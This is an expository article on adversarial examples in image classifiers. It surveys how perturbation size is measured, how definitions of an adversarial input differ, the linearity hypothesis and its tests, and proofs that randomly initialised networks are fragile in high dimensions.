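# High-dimensional geometry and whether adversarial inputs are inevitable

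## What an adversarial input is and how its size is measured

An adversarial input is an ordinary input that someone has changed slightly to make a trained model get it wrong. Most papers call it an adversarial example. In the standard case, an attacker changes many pixels of a photograph by amounts too small to notice, and an image classifier that had labeled the photograph correctly now gives it an unrelated label.

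Researchers have argued for more than a decade over why trained models fail in this way. One family of explanations attributes the failures to high dimension. A colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, and spaces with thousands of dimensions have geometric properties that can leave almost every point close to an input the model gets wrong. If those properties were enough on their own to cause the failures, no training method could get rid of adversarial inputs. Whether they are enough depends a good deal on how we define "adversarial input" and "close".

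### The first cases

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues drew attention to the problem in deep networks. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and looked for the smallest change to each that would make the network output "ostrich". The changes they found were barely visible. The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

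They treated the attack as an optimisation problem of finding the shortest change that produces a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel within its legal range. Because this is hard to solve exactly, they instead minimised a weighted sum of the change's length and the network's loss on the wrong label.

The same paper compares adversarial distortions with random noise, and the results indicate that the direction of a change matters far more than its size. On MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, an adversarial distortion of about 0.06 per pixel was enough to reduce the accuracy of small networks to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, some sixteen times larger, made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

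The harmful directions also caused errors in separately trained networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves, crafted changes against a network trained on one half, and scaled them up to a distortion of 0.1. A network with a different architecture trained on the same half got 98% of the altered images wrong, and a network trained on the other half got 43% wrong. Random noise of the same size caused errors on less than 3% of images.

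### Classifiers, boundaries and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input x, here a list of n numbers, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. It divides the space of all possible inputs into regions, one for each label, and the surface where regions meet is the decision boundary. To change the label, an attacker has to move x across this boundary, so the smallest successful attack is the shortest move that crosses it.

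A linear classifier with two classes labels an input x by the sign of a score w·x + b. Its boundary is flat, and the distance from x to the boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. For a neural network with score Φ(x), the gradient of the score with respect to the input plays the role of w. An attacker holds the weights fixed and uses this gradient to measure how fast the score changes as each pixel gets brighter. Training uses a different gradient, that of the loss with respect to the weights.

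Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, make this precise for ReLU networks, whose score is piecewise linear. A step along the gradient, in the direction that moves the score toward zero, crosses the boundary once it is longer than |Φ(x)| / ‖∇Φ(x)‖, provided the step stays inside the linear piece around x. The result is an adversarial input if the true class does not change within that distance. For example, if the score is 2 and the gradient has length 10, the boundary is 0.2 away.

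Standard attacks use this gradient. The fast gradient sign method, for example, moves every coordinate by the same amount in whichever direction raises the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to change the label that GoogLeNet, another image classifier, gave to a photograph. They moved each coordinate by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the network converts it to real numbers.

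### Measuring the change

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make. The number means nothing until someone says how to measure the change, and the literature mostly uses three measures. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length: square the change to each coordinate, add up, take the root. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. The ℓ0 measure, which is not strictly a norm, counts how many coordinates changed at all. For a 32 by 32 colour image with values between 0 and 1, some sample changes come out like this:

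| Change | ℓ0 | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate goes from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 coordinates move by 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Every coordinate moves by 1/255 | 3,072 | 0.004 | 0.22 |
| Every coordinate moves by 8/255 | 3,072 | 0.031 | 1.74 |

Which change is "smallest" depends on the norm used to measure it, and none of these norms exactly matches human perception, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. For example, *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) shows a photograph of an ox that a network labels "traffic light" after an ℓ∞ attack. The attack leaves visible marks on the smooth sky, whereas the changes from a sparse ℓ0 attack on the same picture are hidden in the grass. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) also proves a trade-off between robustness under different norms,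 so calling a classifier "robust" without naming the norm is not very informative.

Comparisons across image sizes need one more unit. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, convert an ℓ2 budget ε into a mean squared error, ε²/n, the average squared change per coordinate. The distortion that Szegedy and colleagues report is the square root of this. An ℓ2 budget of 1 spread evenly over 3,072 coordinates changes each by 0.018, but over the 150,528 coordinates of a 224 by 224 colour image it changes each by only 0.0026. The per-pixel change that fools a classifier can therefore shrink as images get larger while its ℓ2 length stays the same or even grows, so a claim that high dimension makes attacks "easier" may be true in one unit and false in the other.

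### Three definitions

Write h for the classifier, c for the true labelling, x for the original input and x′ for the altered one, which must lie within the budget. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, noticed that published definitions differ in what they compare h(x′) with, and sorted them accordingly:

- **Prediction change:** h(x′) ≠ h(x). The classifier's output moves, whatever the truth is.
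- **Error set:** h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The altered input is one that the classifier gets wrong. Diochnos and colleagues call the set of all such inputs the error region.
- **Original label:** h(x′) ≠ c(x). The output differs from the correct label of the input the attacker started with. Their name for this is "corrupted instance".

The definitions coincide when the classifier is right about the original input and the change is too small to alter the true label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that both conditions nearly hold for an accurate classifier and a small budget, so the choice of definition makes little difference in most experiments on photographs. It matters more in theorems, because they cover every point in the space, including those right next to a true boundary between classes.

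The definitions differ most clearly for a perfect classifier. Suppose the task is to say whether the average brightness of an image exceeds 0.5, and take an image with an average of 0.499. Raising every pixel by 0.002 changes the correct answer, and a perfect classifier changes its output to match. This is a successful attack under the prediction-change and original-label definitions, but not under the error-set definition, because a perfect classifier has an empty error set. Diochnos and colleagues therefore assign such a classifier infinite robustness. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) also takes the error-set view, under which an input the classifier already gets wrong counts as adversarial with a change of zero.

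This matters for reading impossibility results. A theorem stated with the error set can only apply to classifiers that make some mistakes. The main theorems of Shafahi and colleagues cover perfect classifiers too, but they compare the output with the class of the original input, so part of what they count may be inputs whose true label has changed. (Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe that result as one about prediction change. The formal definition in the paper itself is the original-label one.)

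The error-set definition is sometimes less generous to a classifier than the prediction-change definition. Diochnos and colleagues tested a simple learning algorithm on random strings of 100 bits, where the true label is "yes" when a certain set of bits are all 1. The algorithm starts from the strictest possible rule, that all 100 bits must be 1, and relaxes it only when it sees a "yes" example. If the set has 20 bits, such examples turn up about once in a million strings. The 7,232 training strings therefore almost never contain one, and the algorithm keeps the strict rule, which has a tiny error rate. To change that rule's output, an attacker must change every 0 in the string to a 1, which takes about 50 changes. To reach the error set, the attacker need only change the 0s among the 20 bits that matter, about 10 of them, because the right answer is then "yes" and the rule still gives "no".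 The same classifier therefore looks about five times as robust under prediction change as under the error-set definition.

"Perfect" can also mean correct on all the data, which is weaker than correct on every input. Petersen and Zech distinguish these by whether the data cover every input that a human could sensibly label. If so, a classifier that is correct on all the data has no adversarial inputs under their definition, which requires the true label to stay the same. Otherwise, adversarial inputs can exist among the inputs the data don't cover. Petersen and Zech give an example in which all the data lie on a single line through the origin, with one class on each side of the origin. A flat boundary through the origin at a very small angle to the line classifies every data point correctly, but it runs close to all of them, so a small step off the line crosses it.

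### Distances and directions in high dimensions

Three elementary facts do much of the work in the arguments about dimension.

Images with n values between 0 and 1 fill the cube [0,1]^n, whose longest diagonal has ℓ2 length √n because each coordinate adds at most 1 to the sum of squares. That length is 1.7 in three dimensions, 28 for an MNIST digit and about 55 for a small colour image with n = 3,072. A perturbation of ℓ2 length 1 is therefore more than half as long as the diagonal in three dimensions, but under 2% as long for the colour image.

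Two directions picked at random in a high-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular. The squared coordinates of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so in a random direction each averages 1/n and a typical coordinate has size about 1/√n. The cosine of the angle between a random direction and any fixed one has the same typical size. For n = 3,072 this is 0.018, so the angle is typically within a degree or so of 90. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) describes the same fact in terms of a sphere, most of whose surface in high dimensions lies very close to the equator.

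The length of a random noise vector grows with the number of dimensions, n. If each coordinate receives independent noise with standard deviation σ, the expected squared length is nσ², so a typical noise vector has length close to σ√n. For σ = 0.1, Ford and colleagues calculate a length of about 0.17 in three dimensions and about 5.54 in 3,072.

They then apply these facts to a linear classifier that errs on 1% of noisy copies of an image. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can cause an error, and it is a normal variable with standard deviation 0.1 in any number of dimensions. A normal variable exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so the boundary must be 0.23 away from the image. In three dimensions, that distance is slightly more than the typical length of the noise. In 3,072 dimensions, it is less than a twentieth of the typical length, and if the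 weights are spread evenly over the coordinates, an attacker can reach the boundary by shifting each value by about one brightness level.

This makes the MNIST comparison less surprising. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 gives a vector about 28 long, but typically only about 1 unit of that length lies along any given direction. The adversarial changes were about 1.7 long, all of it in a direction that causes misclassification.

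### Existence, search and natural occurrence

People often conflate three questions about adversarial inputs: whether an error exists near a given input, whether anyone can find it, and whether anyone would ever encounter it in ordinary use.

The definitions above and the basic theorems on concentration of measure concern only whether nearby errors exist. Concentration of measure is the tendency of almost all points in many high-dimensional spaces to lie near any set of reasonable size. Diochnos and colleagues stress that a nearby error may exist even when computing it is infeasible. Their definitions also assume an attacker who fully knows the classifier, the true labels and the data distribution. Showing that a fast attack exists takes separate work. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) does this for certain kinds of distribution, giving attacks that run in polynomial time whenever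 the error set is not vanishingly small.

People usually search for adversarial inputs with projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps along the gradient and pulls the result back inside the allowed set after each one. This method is not guaranteed to find the nearest error. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) note in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* that finding it is NP-hard in general. A successful search therefore gives an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error, but a failed search does not show that there are no errors in the allowed set. Shafahi and colleagues list many published defences that looked sound until somebody tried a better attack. To prove that no adversarial input exists, Petersen and Zech describe a different calculation, which computes upper and lower bounds layer by layer through the network. If the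 final bounds on the score have the same sign, every input within the budget gets the same label. The bounds can be loose, so failing this test does not show that an attack exists.

The distance from a typical input to the nearest error is a poor guide to how often errors occur in ordinary use, which depends on the probability of the error set. Ford and colleagues tested a network on an image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 colour images. Adding random noise of length 2.22 made the network mislabel the image as "frog" about once in 500 tries, while a gradient search found an error at a distance of 0.159. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier guessed that adversarial inputs are so improbable that test sets rarely or never contain one, yet lie near virtually every test image, though they said they did not know how often such inputs appear. Gilmer and colleagues later built an artificial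 case much like this, using points on two spheres in 500 dimensions. Their trained network made no errors on 20 million random points, but a gradient search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, which has radius 1.

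## The linearity hypothesis and its tests

When Szegedy and colleagues first described adversarial inputs, they suspected that the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks caused them. They pictured the errors as tiny pockets spread throughout the input space, like the rational numbers among the reals. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turn this analogy into a classifier that labels each number by its sign but gives every rational number the wrong label. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier makes no errors on a random test set, yet there are errors arbitrarily close to every test point. The analogy does not explain why training would produce such a rule.

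Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks are fragile because they respond almost linearly to their inputs, and a linear response to thousands of input values is easy to exploit. Later authors call this the linearity hypothesis. It is the simplest argument connecting adversarial inputs with high dimension.

### Many small changes and one large effect

A linear score w·x has n weights, and an attacker may change each coordinate of x by at most ε. Adding η to the input changes the score by w·η, the sum of the n products wᵢηᵢ. Each product is largest when ηᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ, so the change that raises the score most is η = ε·sign(w). The score then rises by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn, where m is the mean absolute weight. To lower the score, the attacker subtracts the same change. For a given m, the total effect is proportional to n, even though the limit on each coordinate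 stays at ε.

Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect. If a separate coin toss decides whether each coordinate moves by +ε or −ε, the products have random signs and mostly cancel. Their sum has mean zero and standard deviation ε‖w‖₂, which is εm√n if all the weights have the same magnitude and about a quarter more if they follow a normal distribution.

For example, let ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1. For an MNIST digit, with n = 784, the worst-case change moves the score by 0.78 and random noise typically moves it by 0.028. For a 224 by 224 colour image, with n = 150,528, the figures are 151 and 0.39. The worst-case change moves the score √n times as far as the noise typically does, which is 28 times as far for the digit and 388 times as far for the larger image.

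Goodfellow and colleagues compare a linear model's behavior to "accidental steganography" because the model responds to whatever lines up with its weights, even if other signals in the image are much stronger. They also point out that an 8-bit image file discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. A sensible classifier should therefore ignore changes below that size, but a linear one with enough inputs may not be able to.

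### The fast gradient sign method

If networks are nearly linear, the best attack on a linear model should work on them too. If J is the network's loss on the correct label, a small change η to the input makes the loss roughly J + η·∇J, where ∇J is the gradient with respect to the input. This has the same form as the linear score, with ∇J in place of w, so the same reasoning gives the fast gradient sign method, η = ε·sign(∇J), which needs only one gradient calculation. For logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, this is exactly the most damaging change within the budget. For a deep network, the method's success depends on how accurate the linear approximation is, so Goodfellow and colleagues took that success as evidence for their hypothesis.

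"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014) reported results on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25. The error of a logistic regression model that separated 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. This ε is large by the standards of photographs, since it is a quarter of the range from black to white and allows an ℓ2 change of up to 7 in an MNIST image. The paper justifies it by noting that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white and that people can still read the altered digits easily.

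They then trained a maxout network on an equal mix of ordinary digits and fresh attacks computed against its current weights. Its error under attack fell to 17.9%. Two control networks trained with random noise instead had errors of 86.2% and 90.4%, so the noise barely helped. The √n calculation explains this result well, because random noise is nearly perpendicular to the gradient and noisy training digits therefore almost never contain the harmful change. But the 17.9% figure applies to a single-step attack and is weak evidence of what a more thorough search would find.

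The hypothesis also predicts that different networks should make the same mistakes if they all resemble the linear classifier that one would fit to the same data. Goodfellow and colleagues tested two shallow models on adversarial inputs made to fool a maxout network. When a linear softmax classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The corresponding figure for a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only near stored reference points, was 54.3%. *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2020) later examined the idea in larger networks. Removing the nonlinear ReLU steps from the later layers of the network used to craft the attacks made them transfer better to other networks, and the paper calls the hypothesis "partially verified".

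The linearity hypothesis also predicts that nonlinear models will resist the attack, but the evidence for this is more mixed. The RBF network still misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits. Its average confidence in those wrong answers was only 1.2%, so nonlinearity made the errors easy to detect but did not prevent most of them.

### Whether the signal grows as well

Tanay and Griffin object that εmn, the amount the attack moves the score, must be compared with the starting score, w·x, because the label changes when the score crosses zero. If an image gains pixels while the typical pixel values and weights stay the same, both quantities grow in proportion to n, so their ratio stays constant.

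They tested this by enlarging the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, using interpolation to fill in the new pixels. They added a little noise to both versions and trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on each. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To make them misclassify 99% of the test digits, the attack needed an ℓ2 length of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, which is a typical change per pixel of 0.164 and 0.155, respectively. The large images had 51 times as many pixels, but the attack was about as visible on them as on the small ones.

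Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with no adversarial inputs. Each image has 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learns weights near zero on the left and equal weights on the right, and it classifies new images perfectly. An attacker has to turn 5,000 pixels from black to mid-grey to reach the SVM's boundary, which is an ℓ2 change of 35 and plainly visible. Going further produces a genuine member of the other class. They admit that the problem is very artificial, but one counterexample refutes the claim that linearity and high dimension always produce adversarial inputs.

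The enlargement experiment shows only that adding dimensions can leave a classifier no more fragile than before, not that it usually does. Interpolated pixels mostly repeat their neighbours, so the classifier's evidence adds up as fast as the attacker's changes do. Other new dimensions may not behave this way.

### The calculation with the length of w held fixed

Part of the disagreement comes from the size of the weights. Multiplying every weight and the bias by ten multiplies both the score and the attack's effect by ten, but changes no label. Rescaling w and b so that w has ℓ2 length 1 removes this freedom. The absolute score |w·x + b| is then the ℓ2 distance D from x to the boundary.

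If the n weights have equal size, each is now 1/√n. Random ±ε noise typically moves the score by ε, whatever the dimension. The worst-case change moves it by ε√n rather than by an amount proportional to n, so the smallest ε that reaches the boundary is D/√n. The table gives both movements for ε = 0.01 and the smallest successful ε under two assumptions about D.

| | n = 784 | n = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
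| Typical score change from random ±0.01 noise | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Score change from 0.01·sign(w) | 0.28 | 3.9 |
| Smallest successful ε if D stays at 2.8 | 0.1 | 0.007 |
| Smallest successful ε if D starts at 2.8 and grows as √n | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Whether high dimension makes ℓ∞ attacks easier depends on how D scales with n. In the enlargement experiment, D grew almost as fast as √n. The attack's ℓ2 length rose by a factor of 6.7, while √n rose by a factor of 7.1. D grows like this when the weights line up with the content of the image. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the image, the terms of w·x cancel as they do for random noise, so D stays about the same and the required ε shrinks as 1/√n. Networks with random weights are closer to this second case, and there are proofs about them that don't rely on an analogy with linear models.

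The linear argument in Petersen and Zech depends on a similar assumption. They show that if the weight vector points in a random direction, the ℓ∞ change needed to flip the label is very likely far smaller than the ℓ2 length of x. The change is therefore small if x has a moderate length. But an image's ℓ2 length grows as √n if its pixels keep the same range of values, so the bound alone does not show that the change per pixel shrinks.

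The distribution of the weights also matters. If only k of the n weights are nonzero and these have equal size, the worst-case change is √k times as effective as random noise, not √n times. A classifier that uses only ten pixels of a large photograph is therefore no more fragile than it would be if the photograph contained only those ten.

### Worst-case and random directions

The gap between worst-case and random directions remains after the change of scale because it compares two changes to the same input. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved a more general version of this result in *Robustness of classifiers*. If an n-dimensional input is at ℓ2 distance r from the nearest boundary of a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary in a random direction is, with high probability, of order r√n.

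They also considered an attacker who searches for the best direction only within a random k-dimensional subspace. This attacker needs a change of about r√(n/k) once k is reasonably large. If k is 1% of n, the required change is only about ten times the smallest possible one. An attack can therefore be mostly random and still succeed with a modest change.

The theorem extends to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries curve gently. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by the largest ball that fits against the boundary from either side. For a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions, the theorem requires this ball's radius to be at least 500 times r. This is a demanding condition, but they report that the predicted distances closely match those of trained image networks, and infer that the boundaries near real images are fairly flat.

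The paper calls this a "blessing of dimensionality", because a classifier can withstand random noise even at points very close to its boundary. For the same reason, good performance on noisy images is weak evidence of robustness to attack. But the theorem only relates random noise to the worst case for a given r, and does not imply that r shrinks as n grows.

### How linear trained networks are

All of this assumes that the score is linear, or the boundary nearly flat, over the distance an attack covers. One kind of evidence comes from pictures of small slices through the input space. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) reproduces slices around random CIFAR-10 images, with one axis along the gradient attack and the other along a random perpendicular direction. The boundaries look roughly straight, but a straight boundary does not require a linear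 score. For example, the nonlinear score (w·x + b)³ has the same boundary as the linear score w·x + b.

Some papers measure how linear a network is by how well an attack works on it. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) treats a larger drop in accuracy under the fast gradient sign method as evidence that a network is more linear. This can't test the linearity hypothesis, because it assumes the link between linearity and vulnerability that the test is supposed to establish.

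Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured linearity without relying on attack success. The score of a ReLU network is piecewise linear, and a new linear region begins whenever a unit switches on or off. Their algorithm works layer by layer to find every point on a straight line through the input space where this happens. They applied it to the line from a test image to the adversarial version made by the fast gradient sign method, and to lines of the same length in random directions.

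The line between an image and its adversarial counterpart crossed many of the network's linear regions, whereas it would have stayed in one if the network were linear between them. There were also more crossings along the attack than along random directions. In one set of comparisons for ordinarily trained networks, the median ratio of attack crossings to random crossings was 1.36, with the middle half of the ratios between 0.99 and 1.76.

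Crossing many regions would not matter much if the gradient were about the same in all of them, and Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that the hypothesis only needs the gradient to be reasonably constant. So they compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the way and found an average difference of more than 250%. They conclude that the basic assumption of the linear explanation is false.

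This seems right about local linearity, but it doesn't refute all of the original argument. The fast gradient sign method succeeds if the loss keeps rising along one chosen direction, which can happen even while the gradient changes a great deal in the thousands of others. If the difference between gradients is measured relative to the length of the starting gradient, an average above 250% means that the later gradients are on average at least 1.5 times as long as the first, so the network would be getting steeper on the way to the error.

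*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) tested linearity by changing the models. Its experiments suggest that linearity alone may not account for the loss of accuracy under attack, and that it has a stronger effect when combined with the usual requirement that a classifier's output probabilities add up to one.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, examined the boundary in many directions. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the shortest change that altered the label, then for the shortest one perpendicular to the first, and so on until they had 50 perpendicular directions. They also sampled 100 random directions within the space these span. They did this for two network architectures, each with and without adversarial training.

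The boundary stayed close in all of these directions, and its distance grew slowly and smoothly with each added direction. For an ordinarily trained network, a step of ℓ2 length 0.25 along the first direction reduced accuracy from 95% to 2%, and the same step along the tenth reduced it to 10%. Errors this widespread are hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial inputs lie in isolated pockets, and they fit Goodfellow and colleagues' earlier prediction that such inputs would fill broad subspaces.

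In a strictly linear classifier with ten classes, at most nine flat boundaries separate the correct class from the others. An exact search of this kind would therefore find at most nine perpendicular directions that lead to a boundary, because any further perpendicular direction would run parallel to all the boundaries. Paiton and colleagues found 50 directions for every image. Their search was approximate and had to keep pixels within their legal range, so the count doesn't strictly disprove linearity, but it suggests that the boundaries bend enough to surround the image on many sides.

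They measured this bending at ten boundary points for each of 50 of the images. They used networks with a smooth activation function because a ReLU network's boundary is made of flat pieces. At every point, the boundary curved toward the image in some directions and away from it in others. It curved more within the subspaces of nearby errors than within random subspaces, which fits the extra region crossings that Sotoudeh and Thakur found along attack directions.

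Adversarial training made the boundaries both flatter and more distant. After this training, the step of length 0.25 along the first direction reduced accuracy only from 91% to 80%. The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the architecture did. Sotoudeh and Thakur had similarly found that the same change in input crossed up to five times fewer linear regions in robustly trained networks.

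If networks were vulnerable to adversarial inputs because they are too linear, adversarial training should make them less linear, but it seems to make them more linear. This doesn't show that flatter boundaries cause the robustness, because adversarial training changes several things together. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether the flatness produces the robustness, the robustness produces the flatness, or something else produces both.

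### Too linear or too steep

"Too steep" describes the fault better than "too linear". Petersen and Zech's formula for the distance to the boundary is |Φ(x)| / ‖∇Φ(x)‖, so a network is fragile where its gradient is large relative to its score. A network that is perfectly linear around an image can be very robust there if the slope is gentle enough. Petersen and Zech also prove a robustness guarantee that holds for nonlinear scores too. If the score is at least s on the correct side of zero and changes by at most C per unit of ℓ2 distance, no adversarial input is closer than s/C.

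ReLU networks can, in principle, have gentle slopes. Petersen and Zech show that for any finite training set whose two classes don't overlap, some ReLU network labels every training point correctly and has no adversarial input within a set distance of any training point, equal to half the distance between the closest two points of opposite classes. They don't show that training would find this network, and the guarantee covers only the neighbourhoods of the training points.

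A classifier needs some slope because its score has to change between one class and the other. In the problem with black and white half-images, all of the slope points from one class to the other and does no harm. Slope is harmful in directions that have little to do with the class. Tanay and Griffin explain how a linear classifier can acquire this harmful slope with almost no loss of accuracy, through what they call boundary tilting. If the data hardly vary along some direction, a classifier can put a large weight on that direction without changing many labels on real data. The boundary then tilts until it runs close to the data, as in the earlier example of data on a single line.

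In their worked example, the data have variance 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees along the second direction changes the label of only 0.2% of the points, but it shrinks the typical distance from the data to the boundary to about a sixth, which is the ratio of the cosines of the two angles. They also found that the boundary of a linear SVM with too little regularisation (a penalty that discourages large weights) tilts in this way as the SVM overfits its training data.

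*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing this tilt. That would explain why boundaries move away from images, though it explains less about why they become flatter. There is evidence that tilting does not account for every adversarial input. A step along a low-variance direction leaves the region that real images occupy, but *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites a 2019 finding by Stutz and colleagues that some adversarial inputs lie inside that region.

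How far a small perturbation can move a classifier's score depends separately on the steepness of the score and the number of pixels, n. If the score's gradient has ℓ2 length G, an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can move the score by at most εG√n, to a linear approximation. The largest possible change comes near that limit when the slope is spread over most of the pixels. With G fixed, extra pixels therefore let an attacker move the score by the same amount with smaller changes to each pixel. Whether G stays constant as images get larger depends on how the network's weights are initialised and trained.

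## Proofs that random and gradient-trained networks are fragile

At the start of training, the gradient of a standard network's score has about the same ℓ2 length whatever the image size, so extra pixels help an attacker against an untrained network. Researchers have since proved much more about networks with random weights, and somewhat less about networks trained by gradient descent. A separate result covers networks with too few parameters. The cause of the fragility and the likely remedy differ between these cases.

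### The slope of an untrained network

Training usually starts from random weights with mean zero and variance 2/k, where k is the number of inputs to the unit that the weight feeds. This method, called He initialisation, keeps signals at roughly the same strength from layer to layer. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) proves that this initialisation also makes the expected squared length of the score's gradient equal to 1, whatever the image size or network layout.

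The proof writes the rate at which the output changes with one pixel as a sum over every chain of connections from that pixel to the output. Each chain contributes the product of its weights, or zero if it passes through a switched-off ReLU unit. Squaring this sum gives a term for every pair of chains. The terms for two different chains average to zero because the weights are uncorrelated and have mean zero, which leaves one term per chain. Each unit along a chain contributes a factor of 2/k from the variance of the weight and 1/2 from the chance that the unit is on, so 1/k in total.

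A random walk can start at the output and step backward, choosing one of the current unit's k inputs at random each time. Its chance of following a particular chain is the product of the same 1/k factors. The walk has to end at some pixel, so the products for all chains from all pixels add up to 1.

If every pixel has an equivalent set of chains, its squared derivative averages 1/n, so a typical derivative has size 1/√n. The absolute values of the n derivatives add up to about √n. This sum is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, which determines how far an ℓ∞ attack can move the score. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues present the result as a correction to Goodfellow and colleagues, who predicted growth in proportion to n.

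The theorem assumes that each ReLU unit is on half the time, independently of the weights, which is only an approximation. The condition that pixels have equivalent chains holds exactly for fully connected networks. It nearly holds for convolutional networks, whose units each take input from a small patch of the image, with exceptions at the edges. The theorem does not cover residual networks, which add a layer's input to its output. Average pooling, which replaces a group of k values with their mean, should shorten the gradient because its fixed weights of 1/k are smaller than typical random ones. In tests on CIFAR-10, average pooling made trained networks more robust, but by less than the theory predicts.

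The proof applies only before training, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested trained networks experimentally. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, then trained a convolutional network at each size, keeping the structure very similar and the number of parameters the same. After training, the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient still grew in proportion to √n, and the networks trained on larger images were more vulnerable. Accuracy on unaltered images did not depend on image size. Stronger adversarial training reduced the growth and eventually removed it, but accuracy began to fall at about the strength where the growth nearly disappeared.

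The enlarged images contain no information that the originals lack, so harder data can't explain the extra fragility. During training, the gradients shrank on the training images and grew on the test images, and the gap widened with √n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training points, networks may tend to return to the slopes they had at initialisation.

### From a steep slope to a changed label

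Even if the slope at x is steep, a small step may not change the label, because the score may be too far from zero or the slope may flatten along the way. A series of papers rules out both possibilities for networks with random weights. Untrained networks aren't expected to classify correctly, so these theorems use the prediction-change definition, under which an attack succeeds if it reverses the sign of the output.

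Daniely and Schacham (2020) began the series with *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. They considered fully connected ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers and independent normal weights, in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For any fixed nonzero input x, following the gradient for a distance of about ‖x‖/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, flips the sign of the output with probability approaching 1 as the input dimension n grows.

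An image's ℓ2 length ‖x‖ is √n times its typical pixel value, so the attack has an ℓ2 length of about one typical pixel value, spread over the whole image. This is about as short as an attack on such a network could be. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) note in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that even for a linear classifier with random weights, a change much shorter than ‖x‖/√n will usually fail.

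Daniely and Schacham stress that their result holds for any distribution of inputs, including those for which some other classifier would be robust. The fragility comes from the network and its random weights, whereas in the theorems about every possible classifier it comes from the distribution of the data.

### Why a random network is nearly linear

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, give the clearest account of the mechanism. They scale the input x to have length √n, so a typical pixel has size about 1. With high probability, the score at x is at most some constant and the gradient's length is at least another. If the gradient stayed the same throughout the step, a step of constant length would take the score past zero.

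The main step of the proof is to show that, for a smooth activation function, moving a distance R changes the gradient by at most about R/√n, again ignoring logarithmic factors. Each hidden unit bends the score only along its own weight vector, and any given direction is nearly perpendicular to almost all of those vectors. The bends also have random signs, so they mostly cancel. The network is therefore close to linear over any distance much shorter than √n, and the attack needs only a constant distance.

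If the score is 1 and the gradient has length 0.5, for example, the boundary is about 2 units away. That is 3.6% of the length of a 32 by 32 colour image scaled in this way, and 0.5% of the length of a 224 by 224 image.

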